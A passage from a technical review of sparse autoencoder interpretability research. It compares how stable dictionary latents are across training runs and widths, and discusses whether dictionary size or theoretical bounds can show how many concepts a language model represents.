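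The pooled SAE also performed about as well as a standard TopK SAE on other tests. It was slightly better at identifying a known property with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656), and its automatic explanations scored higher (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents changes a targeted property (0.258 against 0.269 and 0.090 against 0.107).

Some of the stability follows from the selection, because the pooled dictionary is built from the latents that other runs find most often. A more demanding test would compare two pooled dictionaries built from separate sets of runs. The pool also depends on the order in which the procedure processes the latents. Suppose latent B has a cosine of 0.75 with both A and C, which have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. If the procedure starts with A, it keeps A and C, but if it starts with B, it keeps only B.

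Pooling can't fill a dictionary of this width with latents that nearly always recur. In an ordinary run, about 8,600 of the 16,384 latents have matches in at least 95% of other runs. These are mostly the same latents each time, so pooling more runs adds few new ones, and nearly half the dictionary has to be filled with less reliable latents. In one example, the selected latents had reappearance probabilities as low as about 0.3.

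The final training step also undid some of the selection, because some latents drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. They point out that their result doesn't show that a single run could be equally stable without a trade-off, since the pooled dictionary draws on many runs.

### Representational atoms

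Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim about training. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, they argue that an SAE with suitable activation thresholds can identify the fundamental units of a model's activations, which they call atoms, with high "fidelity" and "stability". They use "stability" to mean that the latents in one dictionary are distinct enough for each activation to have only one sparse description, not that retraining would produce the same latents.

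Atoms, in their definition, are directions that overlap very little and can make up every activation exactly, using at most $K$ at a time. Fidelity is the same as explained variance. Stability comes from a classical result about sparse sums. If $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions, and

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1},$$

then no two different combinations of up to $K$ directions add up to the same activation. With two active latents, the overlap must be below 0.33, and with 50 it must be below 0.01.

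Few dictionaries meet this condition for every pair of latents, so the stability score is the largest share $q$ for which it holds:

$$q^* = \sup\left\{q : \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1}\right\}.$$

Here a share $q$ of pairs overlap by no more than $\mu_q$, and a share $q$ of inputs activate no more than $K_q$ latents.

Hu and colleagues measure overlap after rescaling the space so that activations are equally large, on average, in every direction. They do this because stretching the activation space and adjusting the next layer to undo the stretching would change the angles between latents without changing the network's behavior. This is also an objection to the usual 0.7 threshold on decoder cosines.

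A perfect score on both measures doesn't imply that two runs agree. In four dimensions, one dictionary could consist of the standard axes and another of the directions

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

The directions within each dictionary are at right angles to each other. If strengths can be negative, each dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, so both have perfect fidelity and stability. But every cosine between the two dictionaries is 0.5 or −0.5, so they share no latents.

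#### What the identification theorem requires

The theorem concerns SAEs that set weak activations to zero and leave strong ones unchanged. Hu and colleagues use a version called BiJumpReLU, which keeps an activation only if it is above the latent's positive threshold or below its negative one. They allow negative activations because they regard a direction and its opposite as equivalent. This matters for counting because one latent can then respond to two unrelated things. When they compare latents with human categories, they treat each latent's positive and negative activations as separate candidates.

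The proof sets the encoder and decoder to the true atoms and asks whether a threshold can separate the active ones from the rest. Suppose all strengths are positive and lie between $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$, and no two atoms overlap by more than $\epsilon$. An absent atom can pick up interference of at most $\epsilon K z_{\max}$, while an active one can lose at most $\epsilon(K-1)z_{\max}$. A threshold fits between them if

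$$z_{\min} > \epsilon\,(2K-1)\,z_{\max},$$

and the SAE then reconstructs every activation exactly. The theorem doesn't show that training will find these weights, or that no other dictionary would reconstruct the activations equally well.

The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. Hu and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 221,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard geometric limit, implies that at least two of that many directions must overlap by at least 0.02. With that overlap, if the strongest activation is ten times the weakest, the theorem applies only when at most two atoms are active at once.

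#### What the scores measure

The results for Wikipedia text, averaged over six layers of each model, are as follows, in percent:

| SAE type | Gemma-2-2B: fidelity | Gemma-2-2B: stability | Gemma-2-9B: fidelity | Gemma-2-9B: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 | 74.3 | 89.5 |
| TopK, 20 active | 79.6 | 84.9 | 78.7 | 93.4 |
| TopK, 50 active | 88.7 | 39.3 | 87.4 | 49.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 97.9 |
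| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, including two image generators. Its lead over JumpReLU is small here, but JumpReLU's stability fell to 64% on one of the image generators, while BiJumpReLU's stayed above 98%.

The TopK rows show how strongly the stability score depends on the number of active latents. With 50 active on every input, the score is the share of pairs that overlap by less than 1/99. About 37% of pairs of random directions would meet this condition in 2,304 dimensions, and 45% in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B. The trained SAEs scored 39% and 49%, so we can infer almost nothing from their low scores about which directions they learned. An SAE with only one active latent per input would score 100% with any set of distinct directions.

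The dictionaries were also very large for the amount of data. Each SAE had about 221,000 latents and trained on 300,000 activations, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 latents and a billion activations. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues used about 147,000 latents to represent about 123,000 words and phrases from HowNet, a database in which experts label meanings. They report fidelity and stability above 99%. But a lookup table with one latent for each entry would score 100% on both, so these scores don't rule out that the SAEs partly memorised the data.

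Hu and colleagues also found that SAEs with higher stability had latents that were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, data and SAE type. They took up to ten inputs that activated each latent and scored the latent by the share that fit one meaning. A latent that fires on a single input automatically gets a perfect score, so rarely firing latents could account for some of the correlation.

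Even these latents rarely matched a human category one for one. For HowNet's basic units of meaning, such as "bacteria" or "morning", the best single latent in Gemma-2-2B had an average F1 of 0.31, while combinations averaging 62 latents reached 0.81. Some improvement was guaranteed because an algorithm chose each combination to maximise F1, but the gap still suggests that many of the latents are narrower than the categories people use.

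### Repeatable but wrong

Fixing the seed is the easiest way to make an SAE perfectly repeatable. Training then produces the same dictionary every time, including any mistakes in it. Some mistakes recur even when the seed changes, as in the artificial example of hedging.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two latents meant to capture the same feature point 60 degrees apart, at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the feature's true direction, while two latents that coincide could both be wrong by any amount. But low agreement over a whole dictionary doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary misses features, as Song and colleagues showed in a synthetic test with surplus latents.

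Because the true features are known in synthetic data, it can reveal mistakes that repeat across runs. In another test, Song and colleagues generated eight-dimensional activations from 16 features, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs with 16 latents scored 0.97 against the true features, and ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. Agreement between runs rose with recovery of the true features, so they propose using agreement as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown.

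That test was favourable to TopK, because the researchers gave it the right number of latents and set $k$ to the true number of active features. They also chose the active features at random, so no feature implied another. In Chanin and colleagues' example, that kind of relationship led to absorption, a mistake that an SAE would probably repeat in every run. Agreement between runs may therefore be a good sign that latents match the true features in this test, but a poor one in data where some features imply others.

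The mathematical guarantee behind the TopK result doesn't close this gap. Song and colleagues cite a theorem that a suitable set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples is enough to determine a dictionary of $d$ latents with $k$ active at a time. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 examples. The researchers used 50,000, so their SAE succeeded without the guarantee. For 16,384 latents with only three active, the guarantee would need about $10^{24}$ examples.

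Synthetic data are more useful for learning why a method fails. In one experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten equal groups, made the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents for each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents for its 80 features and the rarest gets one or two. The SAE can't learn most of the rare features with any seed, which helps explain why rare latents agree less between runs. Choosing a better starting point would not fix this, because the dictionary is too small.

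If a method fails to recover known features from synthetic data, the language model can't be the cause. Success is weaker evidence of how the method will perform on a real model, because it depends on the data resembling the model's activations. ConSDL recovered known features almost perfectly, but its latents still varied between seeds on real models. TopK did far better than ReLU in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, but several experiments on real models found ReLU more stable.

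### Should consistency be the aim?

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs, alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and to break it down by how often latents fire. One reason they give is that labelling thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels only if they can find the same latents in the next run. They also argue that when an SAE's training data are private, a latent's recurrence across runs gives outsiders some reason to believe that it reflects the data rather than an accident of one run.

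They expect the objection that researchers should study circuits, the larger mechanisms that features form together, before worrying about individual latents. They reply that a circuit is hard to verify if its components change from run to run. They accept that a single run is useful for exploration, but they want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured stability.

Paulo and Belrose instead recommend looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided again into narrower ones. They see little sign that larger SAEs are converging on a universal set of features, since agreement fell as their SAEs and models grew. On this view, two dictionaries can both be useful without either being the correct list.

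Song and colleagues answer that a useful decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable, and they cite the high average similarity of their TopK SAEs as evidence that consistency is achievable. The result shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't refute Paulo and Belrose. The average can be high even when many latents have no match, and even if all the latents matched, they might not be the model's own features.

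How much consistency matters depends on the claim. A researcher who steers a model with a latent can change its strength and observe the effect, and the result holds whether or not the latent appears in another run. But concluding that a model has no feature for deception requires a complete list of its features. Since many latents appear in only one of several runs, failing to find a latent in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature. Counting a model's concepts also requires a complete list, so Song and colleagues' case for consistency is strongest for counts.

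But consistency is weaker evidence when it is also a training target. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, and this can favour settings that produce the same mistake in every run. It would be safer to choose the settings by other criteria, such as recovery of known features in realistic synthetic data, and then measure agreement on new seeds.

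## Does the size of a dictionary show how many concepts a model has?

The width of a dictionary doesn't show how many concepts a model has, because the researcher chooses it before training. Comparing widths could still be informative if all dictionaries above a certain width contained the same features. If a model had 50,000 features, for example, dictionaries with 60,000 and 100,000 latents might contain the same 50,000, with the remaining latents hardly used. Researchers have compared widths up to 131,072 without finding such a point, and they disagree about whether wider dictionaries come any closer to a definitive list.

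### Moving latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no dictionary size yields a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains nothing that breaks down into smaller parts. They trained eight ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304.

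To compare two widths, they transfer latents from the wider SAE to the narrower one, which they call stitching:

1. For each latent in the wider SAE, they find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrower SAE.
2. If that cosine is below 0.7, they call the latent novel and add it to the narrower SAE.
3. If it is higher, they call the latent a reconstruction latent and link it to every latent in the narrower SAE that it resembles this closely. They then swap each linked group as a unit, taking out the narrower SAE's latents and putting in the wider SAE's.

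The swap is necessary because keeping both a latent and its near-copy would add nearly the same contribution to the reconstruction twice. If both fire at strength 5, their combined strength in the reconstruction is about 10.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask checked this division on the two narrowest SAEs. They added each of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time, and recorded whether the reconstruction error fell or rose.

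| Type of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrower SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it and fires on words like "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent is active, the narrower SAE's error rises by 0.59 above its usual level, twice the rise in the wider SAE's error. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The narrower SAE was therefore missing information, and the extra latents in the wider one did more than subdivide what the narrower one already captured.

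Training differences alone would make a few latents look novel. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6% would count as novel with no change in width. Here, 43% count as novel, so width still has a large effect. The exact share is less meaningful, because nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper uses 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

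In GPT-2, the average squared error fell with every doubling of dictionary width, from 2.72 at the smallest width to 1.14 at the largest, with no sign of a plateau. The last doubling still reduced the error by 6%, although the number of active latents per token hardly changed.

Removing near-copies doesn't reveal a plateau either. Bussmann and Leask built a combined dictionary by going through the SAEs from narrowest to widest, keeping only latents whose cosine similarity to every latent already kept was below 0.7, and then retraining the decoder. The seven SAEs with up to 49,152 latents have 97,536 latents in total, and they kept about 40,000. The combined dictionary reconstructed activations better than the 98,304-latent SAE, but far more of its latents were active at once. A smaller version with 10,485 latents had about 110 active at a time, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar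 width.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the wider SAEs each closely resembled several latents in the narrower one and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. It can also use nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and activate only one. If blue and square always have the same strength, combining them lowers the L1 penalty, as in absorption, so an SAE with enough latents will learn the nine. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would use 100 latents for 20 features, so a wide dictionary can contain more latents than the model has features.

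Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each of the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 SAEs from an average of four meta-latents, drawn from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

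They tested whether these breakdowns make sense by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest latent direction from that SAE, and retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse. So latents in a wide dictionary seem to be built partly from latents already found in a narrow one.

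The meta-SAE only partly explained the decoder directions, accounting for 55% of their variance. That is far more than chance, since four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But the unexplained part of the Einstein latent may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Absorption could also produce some of the parts, such as "starts with E", even if the model had a separate, indivisible feature for Einstein.

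On eight datasets, Leask and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a dictionary's width and how accurately its best single latent detects known properties of text, such as language or sentiment. One might expect accuracy to improve with width if wider dictionaries were steadily approaching the model's own features. They advise choosing a width to suit the task and remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

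### A theory with a fixed list of features

Peng and colleagues defend the idea of a fixed list by working out what SAEs of different widths should learn if one exists. Their atomic theory starts from a single postulate, which is an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis. It states that $M$ feature directions of $d$ numbers each, the columns of a matrix $A$, combine with non-negative strengths $z(x)$, at most $K$ of them above zero, to give the model's vector for an input:

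$$f(x) = Az(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The directions have length 1, and for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 they satisfy

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}.$$

The second condition ensures that two different descriptions with $K$ active features never add up to the same vector. Their difference has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and the condition prevents $A$ from mapping it to zero.

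The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any rival that also reproduces every $f(x)$ exactly. Suppose the rival has $m$ directions, uses at most $k$ at a time, and meets the same kind of condition. If the features combine freely enough, then

- $k \ge K$, so no rival can use fewer active directions;
- if $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order;
- if $m < M$, then $k \ge 2K$.

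With 50,000 features and at most 40 active, for instance, a dictionary with just one direction fewer would need at least 80 active on some inputs. For almost every choice of feature directions, Peng and colleagues prove a further bound, which is much stricter in high dimensions:

$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}.$$

In 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the directions would require at least 309 active at once.

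If the postulate is true, these results give the number of features a precise meaning. $K$ is the smallest number of active directions that can reproduce every activation exactly, and $M$ is the smallest width at which $K$ are enough. A dictionary's width still doesn't count its features, since one can always add a direction that is never used. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a trained SAE, because SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly.

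"Freely enough" is a strong condition, because it requires every set of $K$ features to occur together, with strengths that vary independently. The coloured shapes meet neither requirement, because nothing was both blue and red, and blue and square always had the same strength. Nine combined latents with one active can therefore reproduce everything that six separate latents reproduce with two active, without contradicting the theorem. Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how many of its features exclude one another, as first letters and days of the week do. Peng and colleagues have published formal computer verifications of their proofs, so any problem is more likely to lie in the assumptions than in the mathematics.

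### What a dictionary that is too small should learn

A real SAE is probably too small for the full list of features, and its reconstructions are approximate. Under what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, such an SAE should recover more features as it grows, starting with the most common.

To state the guarantee, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and rank the features from most to least common. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all the features ranked below $m$. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of width $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

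$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The proof assumes that the SAE may use exactly as many latents at a time as there are active features, that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that no feature always comes with another.

The guarantee covers far fewer features than the principle suggests. Suppose the feature ranked $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is proportional to roughly $1/m$, and the theorem covers the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. Even if $C$ were 1, this would be 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and the SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share. The theory therefore predicts that many latents should reappear at larger widths, but not what percentage.

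A second version of the theorem allows for hierarchies, where child features such as "dog" and "cat" never occur without their parent "pet". It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has one latent that fires whenever the parent is present and another for each child. An SAE with room for only one of these latents would learn a blend of pet, dog and cat. With two, it would learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent would fire for pets in general. With three, it could learn pet, dog and cat separately. The general latent should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and come back when it grows further.

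### Tests from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search, whereas the activations in most other SAE studies each represent a single token. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors. They repeatedly doubled the width from 512 to 131,072 and let more latents be active in the wider SAEs, from 32 in the narrowest to 128 in the two widest.

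The researchers first checked whether latents in a narrow SAE also appear in every wider one. They matched latents one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five wider SAEs. When the researchers instead compared how strongly latents fire on the same texts, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist.

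For Gemini, a second training run at three of the widths shows how much of the loss is due to width:

| Width | Latents with a match in every wider SAE | Latents with a match in a new run of the same width |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 17,856 (54.5%) |

Moving from the SAE with 32,768 latents to either of the wider ones loses only slightly more latents than retraining at the same width, so the instability at that width comes mostly from differences between runs. This is good evidence against the view that widening a dictionary replaces everything in it with finer detail. Wider SAEs also kept about as many broad latents as narrower ones and added rarer ones, whereas k-means clusters all got smaller as their number grew.

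In the same table, the number of persistent latents keeps growing, from about 300 to 3,000 to 16,000, so nothing suggests that SAEs of this size have found most of what there is to find. The 2,974 persistent latents at a width of 4,096 correspond to only about 2% of the widest dictionary.

The second test compared SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, depending on the pair. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of components matched, and usually around 1%. This baseline is easy to beat, since principal components have to be at right angles and can change a lot when the data change. The range for SAEs also mixes easier and harder comparisons, because eight of the ten pairs of collections shared some texts. However, some of the mismatch presumably comes from the random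 seed, so the figures may understate how much SAEs trained on different data have in common.

In their third test, Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect known hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They measured how well the best single latent identified each category in examples they had not used to select it. At every level, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

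In the Gemini SAEs, a general latent for "starts with a" disappears and then returns. For each word beginning, the table gives the share of words on which this latent fires.

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, the SAE has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each with some of the general "a" direction mixed in. The SAE with 131,072 latents separates these directions.

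This result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that width alone brings a general latent back, because the number of active latents changed along with the width. The narrower SAEs used 32 or 64 at a time, and the two widest used 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the narrower SAEs as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that the dip may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

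### How far do the two sets of findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams compare dictionaries in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues measure how many of the wide SAE's latents are missing from the narrow one, while Peng and colleagues measure how many of the narrow SAE's latents survive in the wide one. If 70 of the 100 latents in a narrow dictionary have partners in a dictionary of 1,000, then 70% of the narrow one persists and 93% of the wide one has no partner. Both teams use a cosine of 0.7 for their main results. Leask and colleagues allow several latents to match the same one, which makes fewer of them look new, but the two comparisons would still measure different things. The recovery principle also predicts novel latents, so the stitching results are not evidence against it.

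The main disagreement is about whether latents in wide dictionaries are compounds. Leask and colleagues broke latents from a wide SAE into parts that resemble the latents of a narrow one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, describing a "transform" latent from their 4,096-latent SAE as a mixture of latents from their widest one, including latents for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. The parts are easy to interpret in both cases, so their interpretability doesn't show which dictionary is more basic. It would help to run both decompositions on the same pair of SAEs and compare how much of each latent they explain.

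Sparsity could account for the difference. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the width increased 128-fold. According to the atomic theory, an SAE forms compounds when it can't activate as many latents as there are features present. Peng and colleagues say this happened in large SAEs that Anthropic trained on one of its Claude models, where the SAEs have clusters of similar latents for places in San Francisco. Retraining the wide GPT-2 SAEs with more active latents and checking whether Einstein still breaks into parts would test this explanation, but neither team has reported doing so.

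Researchers also cannot simply allow more active latents everywhere, because this can make SAEs less stable. Raising the number from 32 to 128 in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents reduced the share of latents that persisted from 72.6% to 58.7%. In several of the seed experiments, TopK SAEs became less stable when more latents were active. The theory assumes that the limit on active latents suits the model, but nobody knows the true $K$, so its defenders can blame a result that contradicts it on a poorly chosen limit. A way to estimate $K$ without looking at which latents persist would make the theory much easier to test.

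Differences between the models make it even harder to tell which view is right. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, which gives the SAE in the Einstein example 64 latents per dimension. The widest Gemini SAE has only 43, so the experiments supporting the atomic theory haven't yet reached the same relative width. Embedding a whole text as one vector may also favour broad topics over the word fragments that made up many of the unstable latents in GPT-2. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of ordinary language models next.

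### How many features could fit?

Without any trained dictionary, one can still ask how many features a space of a given dimension has room for. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, answer this for features that are both stored and read linearly. As before, the activation is $Az$, with at most $k$ of the $m$ features active, but strengths may now lie anywhere between −1 and 1. To read feature $i$, the next layer takes the inner product of the activation with a probe vector $b_i$. The result must be within $\epsilon$ of the true strength:

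$$|\langle b_i, Az\rangle - z_i| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every feature and every allowed } z.$$

If $d$ is the smallest number of dimensions in which this is possible, then

$$c_1\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \;\le\; d \;\le\; c_2\,k^2\log m,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $\epsilon$. The lower bound holds as long as $\epsilon$ isn't extremely small. If a decoder can use any method to read the features, classical results show that about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. Requiring a linear readout therefore makes the cost grow roughly with the square of $k$. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't improve this much.

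The right-hand side comes from a simple construction. Give each feature a random direction and use the same direction as its probe. If no two directions have a cosine above $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can disturb any reading by less than $k \cdot \epsilon/k = \epsilon$. The chance that a given pair of random directions exceeds this limit is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/(2k^2)}$. Adding this up over all pairs shows that a suitable set exists whenever

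$$m < e^{d\epsilon^2/(4k^2)}.$$

In the 4,096 dimensions of the Nemotron model, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is $e^{256/k^2}$:

| Features active at once | Features that certainly fit by this argument |
|---|---|
| 2 | about $6 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 4 | about 8.9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 8 | about 55 |

The last row is plainly too low, because 4,096 directions at exact right angles would fit no matter how many features were active. The construction guards against the worst case, in which all the interference pushes one reading the same way, but usually most of it cancels out. With 64 features active at full strength, interference from random directions typically shifts a reading by about $\sqrt{64/4096} = 0.125$. If the model stored 131,072 features this way, only about four inactive ones would read above 0.5 on an average input. Capacity therefore depends heavily on how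 many features are active together and how many mistakes the next layer can tolerate, and nobody has measured either for a real model.

The ceiling comes from the left-hand side of the bound. Garg and colleagues prove it by showing that if $m$ is too large for the space, at least one probe picks up interference above $\epsilon/k$ from each of $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these shift its reading in the same direction, so activating those $k$ together produces an error above $\epsilon$. The proof doesn't give a value for $c_1$, so it shows how the ceiling changes with $d$ and $k$, but we can't use it to calculate the ceiling for a particular model.

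The same paper shows a problem with judging latents by their decoder directions. Suppose "cat" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their cosine is 0.8, so they would count as the same feature under the usual threshold. But the probe $(1, -\tfrac43)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe $(0, \tfrac53)$ does the reverse. Garg and colleagues prove that an entire set of features can have very similar directions and still be read separately in this way, although not if the directions and probes all have a length close to 1. Removing near-copies from a dictionary might therefore remove real features too.

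Even if we knew the exact maximum number of concepts a model could represent, we couldn't infer how many it does represent, because training determines how much of that capacity the model uses. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, for example, stored between two and five features in two dimensions.

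## How can concepts be counted when single latents are unstable?

No method yet turns a set of trained SAEs into a count of the model's concepts. Researchers can count related things, but each count depends on choices they make. For one set of GPT-2 SAEs, the count could be about 8,600, the number of latents that recur in nearly every run, or more than 50,000, a rough estimate of all the latents that such runs could ever find. A curve showing how the count changes with these choices is more useful than either number.

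A model may not have a definite number of features. If Peng and colleagues are right that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, then it does, and these counts are imperfect estimates of that number. But a continuous concept such as temperature may not divide into separate directions that can be counted.

### Six candidate counts

| Count | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
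| Live latents | Latents in one dictionary that still fire | Usually grows with the width and includes near-copies |
| Recurring latents | Latents with a match in most other runs | Depends on the training method and misses many rare features |
| Deduplicated pool | Distinct directions found in at least one of several runs | Keeps growing as researchers add runs |
| Clusters at a stated resolution | Groups of similar latents | The researcher sets the resolution, and large groups agree too easily |
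| Effective dimension | Roughly how many independent directions a set of latents occupies | Many features can share a few dimensions |
| Effective number | How evenly the activity is spread over the latents | Almost ignores rare latents |

Live latents are the easiest to count. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this count measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and that showing these latents are features of the model takes further tests.

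A "live" latent has no standard definition. During training, Gerasimov and colleagues mark a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues call a latent dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million tokens. A latent that fires once every 500,000 tokens would usually be dead by the first rule and live by the second. Gerasimov and colleagues also add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents leave out. The number of live latents therefore depends partly on how strongly the training method pushes latents to stay active.

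A dictionary with no dead latents can still be mostly redundant. Choi and colleagues tested a version of ConSDL on the image model CLIP without the step that corrects shrunken strengths or the penalty on similar latents. None of its 12,288 latents were dead, but 9,270 were near-duplicates of others. On Pythia-160M, the same version had 9,767 dead latents and 2,144 duplicates, leaving fewer than 400. That remainder undercounts the distinct directions, because the rule labels every member of a group of copies as a duplicate, leaving none to represent the direction they share.

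Good reconstruction doesn't show that the count is right either. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data in which some features occurred only alongside others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full list of features. The typical latent had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, and about ten times as many latents fired on each input as should have. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might do better.

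Counting only latents that recur across seeds excludes many that a single run produced by chance, but the count still depends on the training method. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on CLIP. With ConSDL, about 9,000 latents had an average cross-seed cosine above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 with a ReLU SAE. Both methods were applied to the same model, so at least one of these counts can't be the number of its features.

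Part of the difference is in how finely the dictionaries divide concepts. In a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 latents, one latent responds to golden retrievers. At 12,288 latents, six latents correspond to it and respond to things like fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. ReLU and TopK dictionaries have nearly the same golden retriever latent at both widths. One could reasonably count the six ConSDL latents as one concept or as six. Their cosine similarities to the old latent range from 0.65 to 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 would match some of them to the old latent and count the others as new.

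### How the threshold creates the number

The effect of a threshold is easiest to see in a plane. Suppose two directions count as different if their cosine is below 0.7, meaning the angle between them is more than about 45.6 degrees. At most seven such directions fit in the plane, because $360/45.6 \approx 7.9$. With a threshold of 0.9, the minimum angle is about 25.8 degrees, and 13 directions fit.

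These are the largest possible numbers. A procedure that goes through directions in order, keeping each one that differs from all those already kept, can end up with fewer. It stops finding new directions once no gap in the circle is wider than twice the minimum angle. The final count can therefore vary by nearly a factor of two, depending on which directions come first:

| Cosine threshold | Smallest final count | Largest final count | Dimension |
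|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 44 | 2 |

The plane is the same in every row. If activations fill it evenly, as in a continuous concept, the count depends only on the threshold. The dimension stays at 2, but it can't serve as the count either, because two dimensions can hold five separate features arranged in a pentagon.

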